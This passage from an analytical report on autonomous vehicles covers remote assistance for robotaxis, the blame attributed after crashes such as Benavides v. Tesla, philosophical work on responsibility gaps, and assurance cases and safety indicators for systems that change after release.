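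Tesla (2026) told the same regulator that its ride-hailing cars in the area finished every trip that day. Those cars had human drivers, who could each decide for themselves what to do at an unlit traffic light. Tesla was criticising a rival and did not say how many cars it had on the road, but the comparison is plausible. Moving the decision from many drivers to one pool of assistants created a queue.

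Waymo's main remedies were an alert for a sudden rise in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo also changed its staffing for major incidents, but its representatives could not tell the city's supervisors how many people it had added. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it can reduce the number of taxis it offers when its assistants are too busy. A rule like that might have helped at 5 pm. But remedies for blackouts may not cover crowded events. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks, according to KQED.

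### A wrong answer and a call for help

In the Austin school-bus incident, one wrong answer from a remote agent was enough for a Waymo to pass a school bus that was loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and that four others had passed it before the agent answered. The moving traffic may have misled her, or the pictures may have been poor. The investigation is still open, and the preliminary account does not cover what the car would have done without an answer.

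Senator Markey's office has asked whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's typical one-way delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds, compared with 250 from abroad. Unless something was wrong with the link that morning, neither distance nor delay is a very likely explanation. Requiring all agents to work in the United States would not have prevented this mistake.

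Eleven days later, a Waymo braked but hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A driver would have been expected to do both. A driver could also have got out to check her injuries, but nobody from Waymo was there to do that.

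### The other people around the taxi

A driverless taxi's stakeholders are all the people whose work affects its safety or whom it could harm, and remote assistants are only some of them. The table describes a typical arrangement, but details vary between companies.

| Stakeholder | What they can see | What they can do | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labellers, who mark objects in recorded images | The recording, but seldom what the car did next | Label a cone or a pedestrian, or flag a doubtful case | Their work, as software learns to label |
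| Test drivers | The road and the car's behaviour | Take over | Their lives, or their freedom if they are prosecuted |
| Cleaners and technicians | The car at the depot | Clean a camera, or keep a faulty car off the road | Their health; their jobs if they miss a fault |
| Remote assistants | What the cameras send | Answer, suggest a path or, at Tesla, drive | Their certificate or job |
| Emergency dispatchers | Reports from callers and crews | Ask companies to avoid an area; ring the hotline | Time they need for other callers |
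| Sleeping passengers | Nothing | Nothing until they wake | Their lives |
| Emergency crews | The car in front of them | Signal to it, speak to the company, move it if the company releases control | Minutes on the way to a patient or a fire |
| Other road users | The outside of the car, with no driver's face to read | Keep out of its way | Their lives |

Some people fit more than one row. Motional, which is developing robotaxis, told Senator Markey that paths its assistants have reviewed can become training data. The assistants therefore also do a kind of labelling, and better labelling should reduce the number of assistants the company needs.

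Sleeping passengers are easy to forget because most plans depend on the passenger being able to respond. If a trip is interrupted, Waymo's support staff contact the rider, who should stay belted in but may choose to get out. A passenger who is asleep or drunk may not hear them. A taxi driver would turn round and notice. Someone at the company has to decide how long a call can go unanswered before a person goes to the car.

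Emergency crews have more options, but each one takes time. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can move it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the December disruption and agreed with officials that companies rely too much on first responders to move stopped cars. These crews never agreed to be part of a taxi service, and ratios of cars to assistants do not include them.

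### Fifty coding workflows

Software development can have similar ratios. An engineer supervising 50 AI coding workflows, each of which writes and tests changes to a program, would have slightly more workflows to look after than a Waymo assistant has cars. But an unfinished change can usually wait until morning, whereas a stopped car can block an ambulance, and the engineer can refuse to release anything she has not checked.

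But she has to judge finished work, while the assistant mostly answers a specific question. If each workflow produces one change a day, she has less than ten minutes to review each change in an eight-hour day, even if she does nothing else. She will probably read some changes carefully and skim or trust the rest. Bainbridge's doubts about asking people to check a faster machine's decisions seem to apply more strongly here than to the taxi.

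Her 50 workflows can also fail together, like the cars in San Francisco. If they all depend on the same faulty component, she may have to attend to all of them in the same hour. The figure of 50 also leaves out the people who wrote the tests, maintain that component or answer the phone when a customer's program stops working. To find out whether 50 is too many, someone would have to measure how many planted errors she catches with 5, 20 and 50 workflows.

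### Figures the companies keep back

None of the seven companies would tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in, but some offered partial figures. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This may well reflect better software, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew, and Motional did not give the totals.

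To judge how much these systems depend on people, an outsider would need at least:

- the number of requests per trip or per mile, and how many of the answers change what the car does
- how often assistants answer wrongly, and how often the software catches the mistake
- the longest waits, and the number of cars per assistant at the busiest hour
- the length and place of each stoppage
- the number of remote-driving sessions, including those that end safely
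- the number of people in all the supporting jobs, including contractors

California does collect some of this from companies with driverless permits, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports on stoppages. San Francisco wants the data to plan for an earthquake, when far more cars might stop. Tesla's California service does not have to report stoppages. The regulator treats it as an ordinary car service whose drivers use driver assistance, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

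Companies have a reasonable interest in hiding engineering details from competitors, but it is harder to justify treating the location of a car that blocked a public street for 40 minutes as a trade secret.

### What this means for the five views

Automation appears to have removed most of the hours of driving and moved some of the hardest decisions to other people. This fits CIEHF's principle that automation seldom removes people from a system. Still, 70 assistants could not drive 3,000 cars, so driverless taxis are not simply being driven remotely.

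The blackout shows why people who divide tasks between human and machine should specify what happens when the person does not answer. Waymo had assigned human assistants to confirm dark signals, but this arrangement depended on a prompt reply. The blackout also supports the joint view, because neither the cars nor the assistants failed individually. Designers using interdependence analysis could have asked how long a car might have to wait for a reply.

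The evidence gives less support to the view that a person must stay in charge. A remote assistant who sees one moment of one trip is hardly in charge of the taxi, and in Austin human input made the outcome worse. Managers have more control because they can suspend the whole service, but in San Francisco they took nearly an hour to do so.

The events of that evening most strengthen the case for making the company answerable. Waymo decided how many assistants to employ, when its cars should wait and how many people would answer the hotline, and only Waymo had the figures that showed the queue growing. Britain plans to require licensed operators to detect and respond to problems, which would cover this kind of failure. Those who want to map responsibility would also include the dispatchers and firefighters, who did part of the company's work that evening although it didn't employ them.

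## Who is blamed, and whether the blame is fair

Waymo's managers made the decisions that left its cars waiting at dark junctions in San Francisco, so clearly they should answer for the disruption. Some philosophers expect harder cases, in which a learning machine causes harm and nobody deserves blame because nobody could have controlled or foreseen what it did. People who study accidents tend to worry instead that the wrong person will be blamed.

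### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the philosophers' worry its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, it is usually clear who had control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer answers instead.
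3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Its makers cannot predict what it will learn, and it has to make some mistakes in order to learn.
4. Operators often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
5. Some harms will therefore be outside everyone's control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.
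6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so there will be more and more such harms.

In one of Matthias's examples, the software that runs the lifts in an office tower learns by trial and error where people want to go, for instance during a week-long conference on the 34th floor. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the shortest possible, but it could not have predicted this wait.

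Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, divide the loss of control in two. Engineers lose some control over what a system can do, because it may acquire new behaviour, and some understanding of how it reaches its decisions. Both losses cause trouble for regulators, who usually approve a type of vehicle after examining one example and assume that the others will behave the same way. That assumption fails if each vehicle keeps learning from the streets it drives on. Engineers may not even be able to tell whether a mistake came from the design or from something the vehicle learned later.

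Matthias accepts that harm already happens for which nobody is to blame. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, nobody is responsible. Society bears the cost of such accidents, for example through taxes and insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common in hospitals, offices and homes.

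### Taking a known risk

One objection to the third step is that people who release a system can foresee the kind of mistake it will make, even if they cannot foresee each instance. Suppose tests show that the hypothetical taxi's software misreads one road closure in a thousand, and the fleet meets a hundred closures a night. The company can expect a mistake about every ten nights. It doesn't know where the mistake will happen, but it can decide whether to accept that risk or keep its taxis away from roadworks.

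Matthias anticipates a similar argument and replies that knowing 97% of lifts perform close to their optimum is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help assign responsibility. This seems wrong, because we blame drunk drivers for the people they injure even though they don't know in advance whom they will hit. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls that a different point. It looks more like the main point, because the manufacturer has the most control when deciding whether to sell.

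Another of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias thinks the programmer did everything possible and cannot justly be blamed for a false alarm. He may be right, but the designers can still be asked to defend their choice of which patients would suffer from the errors, and whoever decides at the clinic whether a patient should have a second test before treatment can be asked to defend that decision.

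The reply does not remove the gap completely. Sometimes even the kind of mistake is unforeseeable. Sometimes the risk was worth taking and a person is hurt anyway, as when a patient at a careful hospital dies of a rare reaction to a good drug.

### Sharing responsibility among many people

The fifth step assumes that if no one person had enough control over an outcome, nobody is responsible for it. An example discussed in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) casts doubt on this. Two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and each bullet would have killed him on its own. Neither assassin could have saved him by holding fire, yet both are clearly responsible for his death.

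Sander Beckers wants a definition of responsibility precise enough to apply to software as well as people. On his account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The agent had control over the action.
- The action caused the outcome.
- The agent believed that a different action would have avoided responsibility for the outcome.

The third condition is circular, so Beckers restates it in terms of probability. Agents should choose the action that they believe makes the bad outcome least likely. If they can, they should also minimise the probability that they themselves will cause it. An assassin who is certain that the other assassin will fire cannot make the death less likely but can avoid causing it, so shooting violates the second requirement.

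In the taxi's case, suppose the chance that someone is injured at a given closure is 4 in 100,000. An engineer could have cut it to 3 by giving the assistant an "I can't tell" button, and a manager could have cut it to 2 by assigning each assistant fewer taxis. If both knew this and did nothing, and their omissions contributed to the injury, both are responsible, and neither is excused by the other's omission. The manager is arguably more responsible because she passed up the larger reduction.

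If forty engineers each did careful work and none could have foreseen how their parts would interact, sharing responsibility among them does not make any of them blameworthy. The company might still be at fault for not having had anyone check how the parts worked together. Beckers also does not assign blame, because he thinks it depends on further matters such as how bad the outcome was and what it would have taken to avoid it.

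### Accepting responsibility without fault

One can also reject the first step, at least for some kinds of responsibility. A captain is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent for how a child behaves, even when they did not cause the trouble. Beckers mentions both cases but excludes them from his theory because they rest on social expectations rather than causation. A taxi company could take on a similar role by promising to answer for every injury its taxis cause. It would then owe the road worker an explanation and compensation, even if no one had been careless.

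How far this closes the gap depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the problem look bigger than it is. Under strict product liability, the injured worker can get compensation even if nobody deserves blame. But a company's promise to answer for injuries cannot make it deserve resentment for an injury it could not have prevented. The worker's family may want someone to blame as well as compensation, but if nobody did anything wrong, it isn't obvious that they are entitled to that.

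The wrong person may end up accepting responsibility. For example, a hospital could ask a junior doctor to sign a form taking responsibility for software that she did not choose and cannot switch off. Her signature would make her easy to blame, but it would not give her any of the control that makes blame fair.

### Gaps that might be welcome

A few philosophers dispute the last step, which assumes that a growing responsibility gap is bad. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some decisions involve a conflict between values that no option fully resolves. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it may feel guilty whatever she does. Leaving the decision to a machine could spare her some of that guilt, and Danaher counts this as a benefit to weigh against the drawbacks.

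Munch, Mainz and Bjerring go further in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (2023). They argue that it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if they feel no distress and the choice was not tragic. This is one reason to prefer automated decisions where the risk of wrongdoing is high, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Both arguments concentrate on the person who would otherwise have decided, but the patient who does not get the bed also has an interest in who decides, since a doctor can explain her reasons and hear an objection. The machine also probably does not remove the tragic choice. Somebody has to decide whether the software should favour the younger patient or the one more likely to survive, so the hard decision may come earlier, in a meeting that no patient attends. And a company that wants to avoid liability has an obvious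 motive to agree that responsibility gaps are welcome.

These replies leave Matthias's gap narrower than he claimed. It covers only harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from systems that people released with proper care. Such harms are possible, and continuous learning would make them more likely. But the Tempe collision and the San Francisco blackout fall outside the gap, because in both cases a company had made decisions whose risks it could have examined beforehand.

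### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents that many people contributed to but the public blamed on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by putting the blame on an operator who had only limited control.

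One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly, with unreliable instruments, from automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand at that height. Blaming the crash only on pilot error leaves out the part played by the people who designed the pilots' job.

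Porter and colleagues give two reasons why blame tends to fall on the nearest person. That person's failure to step in is usually the contribution to the harm that outsiders can see most easily. The job also exists to stop harm at the last moment, so when harm occurs it seems natural to conclude that the person failed. An investigator can check this conclusion against Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral blame and for a reasonable role. The answer is often a matter of degree, and the operator may deserve only part of the blame.

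They also describe how managers and companies may escape scrutiny while the public concentrates on the operator. A company can use the complexity of its software to avoid blame, or talk as if responsibility had passed to the machine.

Elish's idea describes a pattern but does not establish how common it is, because people who look for examples of scapegoating will find them. The person nearest to an accident can also be at fault. The safety operator in Tempe, for example, was watching television when her job was to watch the road.

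### The clinician as liability sink

The equivalent in law is the "liability sink", a term used mostly about medicine. A patient harmed by bad software advice can usually identify the doctor who followed it, and Porter and colleagues observe that the nearest person is often the easiest to sue. The doctor may then absorb all the liability even if the system was at fault.

Suppose software recommends a dose that is too high, and a doctor prescribes it. She might argue that the software is usually right, that the hospital encouraged her to trust it and that she had only eight minutes for the appointment. These are reasonable explanations, but her professional duty is to the patient and she made the final decision. If she instead ignores a recommendation that turns out to be correct, a lawyer can ask why she rejected it. She therefore faces legal risk either way, while the software's developer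 may face a claim only if somebody can show that the product was defective.

Porter and colleagues cite a proposal that, until product liability law improves, hospitals should use only AI tools that present information without recommending a treatment. The doctor would then make the decision in practice as well as formally. This would protect her but leave some patients worse off, because a good recommendation can prevent a mistake. Information is also hard to separate from advice. A busy doctor may well treat a screen that shows a patient's risk in red as a recommendation, even though it formally isn't one.

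### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people blame the nearest human too readily. The best-known experiments are in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020). Participants read about invented accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much blame each driver deserved.

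In accidents where the main driver was doing the right thing and the second driver intervened wrongly, people put more blame on whichever driver had made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that was the human or the machine. If instead the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it, both were at fault, and when one was human and the other a machine, people blamed the machine less.

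The second kind of accident matters most for Level 2 cars, whose drivers have to catch the system's errors. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might underreact to faults in automated cars. They also warned against letting juries set safety standards case by case, and suggested that national rules might be needed instead.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues at Delft asked whether people excuse a driver who had little chance to take over. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. That is unfair by Porter and colleagues' conditions, under which someone who had no real opportunity to act differently should get less blame, or none.

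However, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reported experiments in which people blamed a self-driving car more than a person driving an ordinary car, whether or not the situation was difficult. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) also reported a tendency to judge automation and its creators more harshly than human drivers. People evidently do not blame machines less as a general rule. How they divide blame seems to depend on who was supposed to be driving, who made the last mistake and how the question is asked.

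All of these participants judged short written stories and had nothing personally at stake. Jurors hear weeks of evidence, including evidence about the company that a short story leaves out, and have to agree with one another. These differences probably affect how jurors assign blame.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a jury had to divide blame between a driver and a carmaker. The pre-trial ruling, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), sets out what the two sides agreed on and what they disputed.

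On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home on a mostly unlit country road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, which limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. He overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and raised the speed to 62, while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

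The evidence against McGee was strong. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later accepted that it was his job to notice stop signs, that he had understood this before the crash, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding it. The junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

The evidence about Tesla concerned what the company knew and what the car did:

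- The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake.
- The owner's manual said that the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla nevertheless let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on this road.
- McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and carrying on with Autopilot.
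- Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

McGee knew that the car would not stop for signs, but he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. He understood his formal role but misjudged what the car could do on the point that mattered most. The drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment seem to have made a similar mistake.

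Tesla asked the court to end the case before trial. Judge Beth Bloom threw out two of the four claims but let the jury hear the claims of defective design and failure to warn. She held that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

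The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) explains that McGee was not a defendant and so would not pay his share. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death*, he had already settled with the Benavides family.

| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fault | 67% | 33% |
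| Matching share of the $129 million in compensation | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | None | $200 million |
| Amount owed under the verdict | Nothing | About $243 million |

Tesla tried to have the verdict overturned, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the outcome could still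 change.

### Was the verdict fair?

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, makes the best case for blaming the driver alone. The victims had argued that the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The business groups reply that these features were not customary in 2019 and that no car on sale that year would have prevented the crash. Braking for objects beside the road could also make a car stop for no reason and be hit from behind. The groups argue that if companies have to pay whenever a reckless person misuses a safety feature, they will stop offering such features.

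The concern about false braking is serious, and Uber's engineers shared it when they delayed their test car's emergency braking. But it does not apply to the other two features. Tesla's own manual named the roads where drivers should use automatic steering, so restricting it to those roads would have enforced a limit the company had already chosen. ConsumerAffairs reports that Mary Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, testified that competing systems from General Motors and Ford monitored drivers' eyes, which suggests that cameras for this purpose were available to Tesla even if they were uncommon.

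Causation is harder for the victims to prove. According to the court's order, their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. But Tesla did not have to be the only cause of the crash, or even the largest one. The jury could believe that McGee might have crashed anyway and still conclude that Autopilot made him more willing to look away.

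Both parties seem blameworthy under Porter and colleagues' conditions. McGee could have kept his eyes on the road and knew that he should. Tesla could have restricted the system, and its records showed a driver repeatedly misusing it. There is no responsibility gap here, because the danger came from an inattentive person and not from something the car had taught itself. A jury could not use any theory described so far to establish that the right split was 67 to 33 rather than, say, 50 to 50. The driver's larger share matches what Awad and colleagues found for accidents in which both human and machine fail, though McGee's conduct was bad enough to explain it without any bias.

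The punitive damages are harder to justify by the same reasoning. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there was no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, because one party's greater fault does not make another's fault minor. The amount is a separate question, and Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case or, failing that, at most three times the compensation actually awarded against the company. That limit would be about $128 million. The appeals court may reduce the sum without changing the jury's finding on who was at fault.

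### Where practice and the arguments part

The arguments about control and foresight imply that several people will often share the blame for one accident. Courts can reflect this only if the right parties are in the case. In Tempe, only the operator faced charges. In Florida, the party with two-thirds of the fault was not a defendant, and the party with one-third owes about 74% of the jury's total award. Both results have legal explanations. In Tempe, a prosecutor could prove a guilty state of mind more easily against one person with a phone than against a company. In Florida, the award included punitive damages, which are meant to deter as well as to match fault. But in both cases, who was punished or had to pay is a misleading guide to who was to blame.

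People also assign blame in ways that conflict with the arguments about what a person could have done. The Delft participants blamed drivers even though they knew the drivers were in a poor position to act. A court could make the same mistake with a driver whose car gave her two seconds' notice, or with a remote assistant who saw a blurred picture. McGee's case is different because he had about 11 seconds in which a glance at the road would have been enough. Evidence on how much time people need to take over should matter a great deal in such trials, because courts can use it to distinguish a person who failed to do a reasonable job from one whose job was impossible.

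Matthias expected society to run short of people to blame, but in Tempe and Key Largo several parties had some control and some knowledge, and the difficulty was deciding how much blame each deserved. These two prominent cases cannot show what usually happens, partly because an accident with no obvious culprit is less likely to reach court. Many other cases end in private settlements. ConsumerAffairs notes that Tesla had settled several similar lawsuits before the Key Largo case, and the public seldom learns from a settlement how the two sides would have divided the fault.

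## Whether responsibilities hold when the system changes after release

A fair judgement about blame depends on who had which duty on the day of the accident. The company may have settled those duties years earlier, when it applied for approval, and its software, its staff and the streets where it operates may all have changed since. These changes can stop the division of duties from working even if no one breaks a rule.

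Suppose a regulator approved the hypothetical taxi on the understanding that its software handles ordinary road closures, a remote assistant answers questions about the rest within ten seconds, and a technician cleans the cameras every night. That may have been sound at the time, but any of these changes could undo it:

- An update lets the software handle more closures by itself. The assistant now gets only the confusing ones, so she makes more mistakes than the company's tests before approval predicted.
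- The company extends the service to a fast road, where a taxi cannot safely stop for ten seconds to wait for an answer.
- Repair crews switch to a kind of barrier that did not appear in the training data.
- Years of cleaning scratch a lens, and the camera sees less than it used to even when it is clean.
- A contractor takes over the night shift and trains its assistants from an old manual.
- The assistants notice that "yes" is nearly always the right answer and begin to give it out of habit.

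Similar changes have happened at real companies. Waymo's fleet grew too large for its rule about dark traffic lights, and Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes "assurance uncertainty", which includes doubt about whether a safety argument remains valid as the system, its surroundings and society's expectations change. Expectations might change, for example, if the public tolerates a certain crash rate in a new service, then finds it unacceptable once a rival's rate is half as high.

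Burton and McDermid also point out that some uncertainty comes from facts missing entirely from a system's model, and that resolving it requires measures outside the system. The taxi's logs could record every road closure that the software recognised, but not those it drove through without noticing. The company might learn about those only if a repair crew complained.

### The muddy sensor

Mondaq's *A practical guide for commercial vehicle operators and transport managers* describes an automated lorry that returns to its depot in winter with road dirt covering much of a forward-facing sensor and is due out again at 5 am. The guide's questions are who checks the sensor, what condition is acceptable, whether cleaning is enough or someone has to recalibrate it, whether a warning prevents automated driving, and who can take the lorry out of service.

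Mondaq leaves the answers to each firm. For a lorry with nobody on board, they might look like this:

| Moment | Who could check | Who may stop the lorry | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in the evening | Yard staff, or the lorry's own diagnostics | Perhaps nobody in the yard | Anyone who walks past the front |
| Cleaning overnight | A cleaner for dirt; a technician for calibration | The technician, if the firm lets her | The technician, and others only if she records it |
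| Departure at 5 am | Whoever the firm has named | The dispatcher or transport manager | Nobody, unless the night's records reach them |
| On the road | The software, by comparing sensors | The software or the operator's control room | The control room, if the warning reaches it |
| After a crash | Investigators | The transport manager for the firm's other lorries; the government for every lorry of that type | Whoever kept the sensor and cleaning records |

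In this version, the people who can see the mud have no power to hold the lorry. That power belongs to the dispatcher, who sees only a schedule. In ordinary haulage, the driver normally walks round the vehicle before setting off, so a firm that removes the driver also removes this inspection unless it assigns the check to someone else.

The firm could let any cleaner put a lorry on hold but allow only a technician to release it. The maker could also program the software not to drive when a sensor is blocked. However, a thin film of salt may shorten a sensor's range without blocking it, and the software may not detect the shorter range.

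In Mondaq's example, nobody checks the lorry before it leaves, and it later fails to detect another vehicle correctly. Investigators would ask whether the software malfunctioned and why the firm let the lorry leave. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the authorised self-driving entity must ensure the lorry can still pass the self-driving test, but that company may have no staff at the depot. Mondaq warns operators that they cannot simply hand responsibility to the technology provider.

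The division of duties between depot and maker also affects what gets reported. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed change to UN guidance on the maintenance problems that makers should report. The change would replace the example of fitted hardware that falls short of its safety specification with one of failure to follow the maker's repair instructions. The new example would cover a depot that wiped the sensor but skipped a required recalibration. If a sensor wore out despite correct maintenance, the old example would fit better, and the maker might learn more about the rest of its fleet from that failure.

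### Updates, diversions and repeated warnings

The same guide describes a fleet operator that receives notice of an important software update on a Wednesday. The vehicles are busy, so somebody decides to install it at the weekend, and there is an accident on Friday. According to Mondaq, investigators will probably ask first what the notice said. If it described an immediate safety problem, the decision to wait will be hard to defend.

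The maker knows how serious the fault is, and the operator knows which vehicles are on the road. The person who postpones the update may know only that it falls on a busy day. A notice that says "do not drive until installed" would give that person enough information to decide, but the maker has a commercial reason to avoid that wording because it grounds customers' vehicles.

In another of Mondaq's examples, a planner wants to send a lorry around a motorway closure to save 45 minutes, but the diversion is outside the conditions in which the lorry is allowed to drive itself. The operator needs a rule that stops the planner from doing this, because even though the lorry might be safe on that road, nobody has assessed it there.

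People can also come to accept small faults as normal. A sensor may report the same problem every week, or the automation may keep disengaging at the same junction. Each event looks minor to whoever is on duty, so Mondaq recommends that operators decide in advance when a warning requires them to withdraw the vehicle or notify the self-driving entity. Tesla's record of George McGee's 23 strikeouts before the Key Largo crash shows that recording such events is of little use if nobody acts on them.

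### Reopening the safety argument

An assurance case can help people decide what to check after a change, provided that it records which evidence supports which claim. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe a set of methods from the University of York for building one. The method for a whole system, called SACE, has eight phases:

1. Define the context in which the system will operate.
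2. Identify hazardous scenarios in that context.
3. Describe how the system will stay safe in normal conditions, difficult conditions and failures.
4. Turn that description into safety requirements.
5. Show that the design meets them.
6. Examine how parts could fail, including mistakes by machine-learning components.
7. Deal with operation outside the intended context.
8. Test the system and check the results against the requirements.

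A companion method, AMLAS, covers each machine-learning component, from its role, requirements and data through training and testing to installation in the system. At the end of each SACE phase, engineers fill in a template argument with the documents they have produced.

Those links let an engineer trace a change through the case. If the taxi company moves into a second city, it has to return to the first phase of SACE, because hazards depend on the setting. McDermid and colleagues give the example of physically identical humanoid robots, which could pose different hazards in a factory and a retirement home. If the company retrains its cone detector on new pictures, it could start with the data stage of AMLAS, then check whether the new detector still meets the system's requirements. If the wait for remote assistants grew longer, the company would reopen the third phase, even though no software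 had changed.

The seventh phase matters most when something unexpected happens. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within its intended context, and handing control to a person when it leaves that context may be impracticable or unethical. A city-wide power failure can take hundreds of taxis outside their intended context at once.

Tracing a change is harder if one AI model does all the driving. Burton and McDermid's 2023 proposals cover only machine learning for specific tasks and exclude such "end-to-end" systems. Companies have since developed these systems far enough that Japan wants UN regulators to consider rules for them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues papers on vehicle regulation, Japan is concerned that the model's decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the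 root cause of an accident. Retraining such a model to recognise a new barrier could change how it passes cyclists, so the company may have to repeat most of its tests after every update.

### Indicators that test the assumptions

A complete safety file can still contain false assumptions, so companies also need measurements from the road, which engineers call safety performance indicators. Lagging indicators measure outcomes such as crashes, and leading indicators measure events that tend to precede them, such as near misses.

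For the taxi, a company might choose indicators like these:

| Claim in the assurance case | Indicator | Response if it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants answer within ten seconds | The slowest 1% of answers each hour | Take taxis out of service until the queue clears |
| Assistants judge closures correctly | Mistakes on recorded closures mixed in with their training | Retrain them or shorten their shifts |
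| The software recognises this city's closures | Closures on the city's list that a taxi passed but did not log | Keep taxis away from roadworks |
| The cameras see well enough | The distance at which a taxi recognises a fixed sign near the depot | Hold the taxi for a technician |

The third indicator uses the city's records because the taxi's own logs cannot include everything the taxi missed, as Burton and McDermid's argument implies. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo added an alert for a sudden rise in requests, which works much like the first indicator.

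Some evidence suggests that leading indicators contain useful information. The European Commission presented a test of several on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people driving ordinary vehicles. The distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving about 88.3% of the time, and the time left before a collision did so about 83.2% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%.

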